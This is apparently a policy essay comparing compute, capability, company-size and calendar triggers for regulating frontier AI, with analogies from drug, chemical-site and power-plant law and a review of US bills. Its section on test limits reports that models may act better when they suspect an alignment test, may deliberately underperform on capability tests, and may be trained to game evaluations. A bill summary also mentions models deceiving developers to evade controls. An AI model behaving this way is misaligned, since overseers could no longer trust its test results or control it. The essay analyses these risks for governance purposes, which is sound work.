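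Four days later, in an amended prospectus for selling its shares, Anthropic agreed that it met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said that this model did not appear to meet it. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show the heap paradox in a real policy, since Anthropic says it has reached the point that its policy calls dramatic acceleration but has not named any model that took it there.

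Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical work on AI development, using AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, carrying out ambitious security projects, and having an outside expert review its risk reports. In November it was still "evaluating the implications". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also working on a policy about the speed of research, because rules on releasing dangerous models may not be enough. This concern seems right, because a company can use models it never releases to speed up its research.

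### How governments use capability findings

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU's threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The act requires it to consider test results, but also the model's size, training data and number of users. It also presumes that a model with at least 10,000 business users in the EU has a large effect on the market. These criteria give the Commission wide discretion and, unlike the companies' frameworks, don't specify a dangerous ability that would be decisive if found.

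The United States had no capability trigger in federal law when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what followed. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order issued in June let companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models.

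The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Within about two months, it had moved from considering a review of every highly capable model, to asking for volunteers, to restricting two particular models. The export directive shows that a government can act quickly without a trigger written in advance. But developers could not have known beforehand which abilities would lead to restrictions, and a measure aimed at particular models sets no rule for the next one.

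Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can give the government better information, but it doesn't specify any test result that would stop a release.

### What the tests can miss

A developer can run the decisive tests only once it has a model to test. By the time OpenAI learned that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, staff were already using the model and a thief could have tried to steal it. Testing partly trained models helps, but later training or better tools can still add abilities. Acceleration in research is even harder to catch in time. Zinner found that Anthropic warned in its first share filing, in October 2026, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until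 afterwards. A week later the company added that this had already happened.

Tests also become too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It noted some poor judgement on open-ended research and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate demanding research projects lasting several weeks. Drawing also on a little further evidence from Anthropic, it described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Comparing a model with the trend is sensible when better tests don't exist, but a model that is on trend can still be unsafe, particularly when the trend is steep. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own.

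When a test is too easy to rule out a danger, a developer can still apply safeguards as a precaution. But if the developer can never rule out any danger, it has to restrict many harmless uses or rely on its staff's judgement about which dangers are real, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

Another problem is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave better than it otherwise would, and in a test of ability it may deliberately do badly. Suspicion doesn't prove that either happens, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

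Training can also distort test results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on them. She adds that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong, so auditors often have little to verify.

Developers also largely grade themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In October 2026 METR published an outside check on one such assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly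 on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's later team had far better access and faced no veto, but had to accept heavy redactions. Lawmakers have been reluctant to require outside evaluators. CSIS notes that California and New York both dropped the requirement from their bills, while Illinois kept it.

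Companies that grade themselves have sometimes reached inconvenient conclusions. OpenAI announced its unfavorable conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it, and Anthropic told potential investors that it had met a threshold it might have preferred to stay below. General law probably helped in Anthropic's case, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. No comparable law requires a company to tell the public how close it is to 2 before it gets there.

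## Which kind of trigger catches gradual change better?

Capability triggers catch more kinds of gradual change than compute triggers, because a model can become more dangerous with little or no extra training. But capability triggers work only if somebody runs good tests, and neither kind works well for research that stays inside a company. Rules that cover a whole company, or that apply on fixed dates, can fill some of these gaps. Lawmakers faced much the same choice before AI, when chemists altered banned drugs, factories stored modest amounts of many hazardous substances, and owners rebuilt old power stations one repair at a time.

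### Variants of banned drugs

If a law bans drugs by name, a chemist can change a molecule slightly and sell the result legally. American chemists did this with fentanyl and other opioids in the early 1980s, and a botched batch of one variant left several young Californians with permanent symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. As most courts read it, the act treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if both of these are true:

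1. Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted legal categories.
2. Its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or stronger, or the seller intends or claims that it is.

Prosecutors must always compare the substance with a drug on the official list, so a chemist who makes ten small changes in a row can't defend the tenth variant by comparing it with the ninth, as the maker of a medical device could. But by the tenth change, the molecule may differ so much from the listed drug that it fails the structure test, even if it has the same effect.

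Nobody knows exactly how similar a drug must be to a listed one to count as "substantially similar." In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug alphaethyltryptamine because chemists disagreed about whether it was close enough to the listed drugs, and a seller could not have known the answer. Appeals courts have mostly rejected the same argument about other drugs. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court made the law less unfair to sellers by requiring proof that they knew either that the substance was illegal or which features made it an analogue. That year an appeals court also overturned the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers who sold incense, because the trial judge had told the jury it could infer that they knew about the chemical structure from their knowledge of the effect. The shopkeepers had offered to let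 the police test the incense and to stop selling it until the results came back.

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 dropped the comparison with listed drugs. It bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition also covers coffee and beer, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food. A seller can't avoid the ban by inventing a new molecule, but might avoid it through an exemption. Two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine. Later that year, the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for getting high were not exempt.

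A 2018 Home Office review found that the act had largely ended open sales in shops, but that street dealers had taken over some of the trade. Official statistics for England and Wales show that deaths involving such substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole family of fentanyl variants, and Congress made the ban permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. The ban covers any variant that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of change to the molecule, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the variant is similar to fentanyl or has any effect. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police encounters with these variants had fallen by about 90% after the temporary ban.

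The ban also covers some molecules that are probably harmless. Early laboratory work by the FDA suggested that a few had little opioid activity and that one might block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Traffickers also had alternatives. They kept selling ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, and another family of strong opioids, the nitazenes, spread after 2019.

Defining a drug by its structure has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a compute trigger. Officials can check the structure before anyone takes the drug, and a careful seller can find out in advance whether the rule applies, but chemists may find a different structure with the same effect. Defining a drug by its effect is more like a capability trigger. The definition is hard to evade, but it covers harmless substances unless legislators exempt them, and somebody has to prove the effect. AI is harder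 to regulate than drugs in one respect, because a developer can keep training a model after release, while a molecule stays the same after sale.

### Adding up modest amounts

The EU's Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976, sets a threshold quantity for each dangerous substance. A site that holds that much must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. An operator might hold several substances, each a little below its threshold, so the directive adds them up. If *q* is the amount of a substance on site and *Q* is its threshold, the duties apply when:

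q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a factory has 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a threshold of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a threshold of 50. Neither reaches its own threshold, but the two fractions add up to more than 1 (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1), so the site is covered. A stricter set of duties, including a full safety report, has higher thresholds of 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 for ammonia. The fractions of those thresholds add up to only 0.365 (0.24 + 0.125), so the stricter duties don't apply.

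Operators calculate separate totals for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards. They may leave out a substance at 2% or less of its threshold, but only if they keep it where it can't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The directive covers about 12,000 sites in the EU, which have roughly 25 to 30 major accidents a year. Nobody knows how many more there would be without the summation rule, which determines which sites must plan for accidents but not how well they plan. The fertiliser factory that exploded in Toulouse in 2001, killing about 30 people, was already subject to the strictest duties.

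Legislators could apply the same formula to training compute. A developer with ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would then score 9 against California's threshold, although none of those models counts now. But the score would mean less than it does for chlorine and ammonia, because ten separate models are not as capable as one model with ten times the compute.

The formula might suit abilities better. A model that was 50% of the way to the threshold for finding software flaws and 60% of the way to the threshold for writing attacks would score 1.1 and get a full review. The score could still understate the danger, because when an attack requires two abilities, their success rates multiply. If a model must both find a flaw and write a working way to exploit it, and it manages each half the time, it succeeds 25% of the time. Raising both rates to 70% increases their sum by 40% but almost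 doubles the chance of a successful attack, to 49%.

### Repairs that rebuild a power station

American air-pollution law exempted an existing power station from the strictest standards until its owner modified it. Congress defined a modification as "any physical change", or change in the method of operation, that increases emissions. Read literally, this definition could include replacing a leaking pipe, so the EPA exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. It judged case by case whether work was routine, based on the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost.

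Owners kept old plants running for decades by replacing worn parts. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that a Wisconsin utility's plan to replace major components of a 1930s plant went beyond routine repair. The government sued several more utilities in 1999. One of them, American Electric Power, agreed in 2007 to pollution controls costing about $4.6 billion.

The utilities complained, with some reason, that they couldn't tell in advance which repairs would count. In 2003 the EPA offered them a clear test. Replacing equipment with something that did the same job would be routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit, kept the unit's basic design and met its existing emission limits. But the 20% limit applied to each project separately, so an owner could spend the price of a new unit over five projects without ever making a "modification".

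The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. The court held that Congress had written "any" physical change and the EPA could not ignore so broad a word. The older exemption for routine repairs remained, and so did the uncertainty about what it covered. The EPA could have written a clear rule without the loophole by counting all replacement costs since a fixed date.

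A related dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Duke had replaced or redesigned parts of its boilers so that they could run for more hours, and argued that this was not a modification because emissions per hour stayed the same. The EPA measured emissions per year, which would rise. The Court allowed the EPA to use the yearly figure for this part of the law. Whether something has changed can therefore depend on the measure used, and the same applies to an AI model that people start to use more intensively.

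### Five cases from AI

Under a firm-based trigger, a company takes on duties once its revenue or AI spending passes a threshold, and those duties can cover all its models and its research. Under a calendar-based trigger, a company must do something on set dates, such as file a risk report every six months, however little has changed since the last one.

| Case | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Firm-based trigger | Calendar-based trigger |
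|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model with no new dangerous ability | Applies, though the model is harmless | Does not apply, if the tests are good enough to show this | Applies if the company is large | Applies on the next date |
| A small model distilled from a large one | Misses it: too little training compute | Catches it if somebody tests it | Catches it only if a covered company made it | Catches it only if its maker must report |
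| The same model, given more computing when people use it | Misses it: no new training | Catches it if the tests used as much computing | Covers the developer, but not outsiders running a downloaded copy | Catches it at the next review, if that repeats the tests |
| Ten minor updates in a row | Catches them only if total compute passes the threshold | Catches them if it measures from a fixed baseline | Covers the company throughout, whatever the size of each update | Catches them together, up to one interval late |
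| Automated AI research inside a company, with no release | Catches large training runs, but not a faster pace of research | Catches it if there is a threshold for it and a sound way to measure it | Catches it if the duties extend to internal use | Catches it late, if reports cover internal use |

When a large but harmless model passes the threshold, the present laws mostly require tests and paperwork. The same false alarm would be serious if passing the threshold meant a ban or a long wait for approval.

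**The distilled model** is a problem for every kind of trigger. A capability trigger formally covers it, but a small team that can train such a model in an afternoon is unlikely to have experts who can test whether it helps with biological weapons. Unless a regulator or the website hosting the model tests it, nobody will know that the trigger applies. A firm-based trigger also misses this team because it spends almost nothing.

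**Using more computing when a model runs** is like running Duke's boilers for longer. A model that nearly always fails when testers give it one or two tries at an attack may succeed for someone who can afford a hundred. Whether a capability trigger catches this change therefore depends on how much computing the testers paid for.

**Ten minor updates** are the case closest to the continuity argument, and whether a rule catches them depends on its details. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and each update adds 10^24. After ten updates the total is 9 × 10^25, which is still below California's threshold, although well-chosen training of that size can improve a model considerably. A capability rule would also miss the series if it compared each version with the previous one, but would catch it if it compared each version with the last fully tested one. A report every six months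 would also catch the whole series, but a company that updates its model every two weeks would make 13 updates between reports.

**Automated research** is the hardest case because the danger comes from how quickly a company improves its models, even if no single model is alarming. A rule could set a threshold for the pace of research, as Anthropic's policy does, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had proposed that developers monitor it and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation work out a method later. Khan objects that this duty would bind no one until the method exists, because nobody can yet define what developers must monitor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put California's law into practice, also lists recursive self-improvement among the problems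 the state has yet to address. A firm-based rule has an advantage here because it could require a company to record which research decisions people still make, without anyone first agreeing on how to measure the pace.

Capability triggers do best across the five cases, but nearly every entry in their column is conditional. The choice of cases also puts compute triggers at a disadvantage, because some of the cases are known ways to get around a compute threshold. The five cases leave out the more ordinary situation in which a much larger model is also more dangerous, where a compute trigger gives the earliest warning.

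In practice, the four kinds of trigger serve somewhat different purposes. Compute or company size can determine who has duties, a calendar can determine when they must reassess, and capability can determine what they must do about the result.

### Cutting a continuous risk into categories

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts how California should approach the most capable models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) admit that thresholds fit the problem badly, because "most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". Thresholds also direct attention to what people can measure, which may be only part of the risk. But the law needs a boundary even when risk varies continuously, because a company either has to hire an auditor or it doesn't.

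They advise choosing the measure that matches the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can use revenue or the number of employees. To prevent misuse of a particular ability, they can use test results. If they worry about society depending on one model, they can count its users, as EU law does for online platforms with at least 45 million users a month.

Bommasani and colleagues also raise practical questions, of which timing may be the most important. For example, a rule on how to select training data can't sensibly depend on the number of users, because the developer wouldn't know the rule applied until it was too late to follow it.

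Outsiders should also be able to check whether a rule applies to a company. New York City requires audits of some hiring software but largely lets employers decide whether their own use of it is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit. The law may not have covered many of the others, but outsiders could not tell. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues think training compute may work best as a first filter. They consider test results and actual impact more promising, but say regulators first need evaluations they can trust. They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure, not just adjust its threshold.

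### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus mainly on companies rather than models. They suggest a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. In their view, much of the risk comes from what a developer does across all its work, including how it protects its models and research secrets from theft and what it lets its most capable systems do internally before outsiders know they exist. A rule attached to a model has to define where one model ends and the next begins, which becomes harder as developers update their systems continuously. A spending threshold would still cover a company that spends billions, whichever training method it uses.

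Covering the whole company is a considerable strength when change is gradual, because neither ten small updates nor a switch from training to heavier use can take the company out of coverage. But coverage doesn't ensure that anyone notices what the ten updates add up to. Unless the rules also specify when the company must test its models and against what baseline, its staff can still approve each update by comparing it with the previous one.

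Bommasani and colleagues are wary of firm-based thresholds because leading AI developers can have few employees, and large companies in other industries might come under the rules merely for experimenting with AI. These objections apply more to counting employees than to counting AI spending, which largely excludes a bank or carmaker that buys a chatbot. Their other example, DeepSeek, is harder for Ball and Ramakrishnan to answer. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for V3's main training run at about $5.6 million. The company spent far more on research and hardware, but as methods improve, a developer with modest spending may be able to match abilities that once cost billions. Companies may also keep their spending just below a threshold, as banks have done with thresholds based on assets.

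### Two ways to combine triggers

A regulator can use one trigger as a filter for another, or apply the rules to any model that meets either one. Suppose a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models, and tests detect 80% of the dangerous models they are used on. If developers test only the models above the threshold, the combination catches 72% of the dangerous ones (0.9 × 0.8). If meeting either trigger is enough, it catches 98%, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons.

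The filter makes testing affordable, but each added filter can only lower the share of dangerous models that regulators find. Regulators would find more of them if either trigger were enough, but then somebody would have to test every small model, and regulators would also have to deal with every large harmless one. The EU takes a middle course and lets the Commission add smaller models case by case. This avoids testing every model, but it relies on someone noticing which smaller ones should be added.

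### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group led by Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, mainly uses filters. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, says it covers only the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. A draft from June had already included a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

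| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
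| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed outside body assess their risk management continuously |

The compute total includes later training, as it does in California and New York. The annual audit adds a calendar-based trigger, but at METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold between audits.

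A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests to enter the higher tiers. In a case almost identical to the automated-research one, a company could raise billions from investors, train very large models and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, and would not have to publish a framework or report risks from internal use.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official is supposed to choose levels that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the official could not lower the compute threshold when those advances make smaller training runs more capable, only raise it as training runs grow.

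How the bill treats minor updates depends on what counts as a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is nearly circular, since a developer would have to assess the risk to know whether it needed to assess it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The definition doesn't require the department to add up successive changes, so the department could repeat the EPA's mistake of judging each repair separately.

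The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar limit. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but only from "a single incident". A harm like that from leaded petrol, which did a little damage to each of millions of people, would not qualify. Perhaps that is right for a law about catastrophes, but somebody else would then have to watch for slow harms.

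Under the bill, government would learn of more risks than it could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no actual harm, including theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The threshold for stopping a developer is much higher. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing the final order would require a fresh finding. The bill therefore allows emergency suspensions but does not limit the normal pace of progress.

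Three competing bills were under discussion by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The Act's July version would have blocked new state rules on the same subjects, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

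Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. Its main trigger is release: a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, after independent bodies had evaluated it. A model only slightly better than an approved one would still need its own approval. How well the trigger works would depend on whether an update counts as a new release. It would also come too late if a company used its best model only to build the next one, and the bill does not directly limit the pace of that work.

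The SAFE AI Act has an earlier trigger. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal or external deployment, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as covering frontier models but gives no figure for compute or spending. The outline also includes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

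Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The center could also require them to maintain a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

A limit on pace would give people more time to learn the effects of one model before the next, but it would not provide a fixed baseline. A company allowed to double its models' capability every year could multiply it about a thousandfold in ten years without breaking the rules. Capability is also hard to measure precisely enough to enforce such a limit. With a margin of error as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a company and its regulator could disagree by a factor of ten about where growth had started.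 Limits on computing power would be much easier to enforce, but developers could still speed up through better methods. The requirement for human oversight may be more practical, since an inspector can check whether a person approved an experiment without knowing how capable the model is.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but if METR's latest rate continued, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times in 18 months. The first models the regulator tested could then complete tasks about 32 times as long as those Congress had in mind when it wrote the law.
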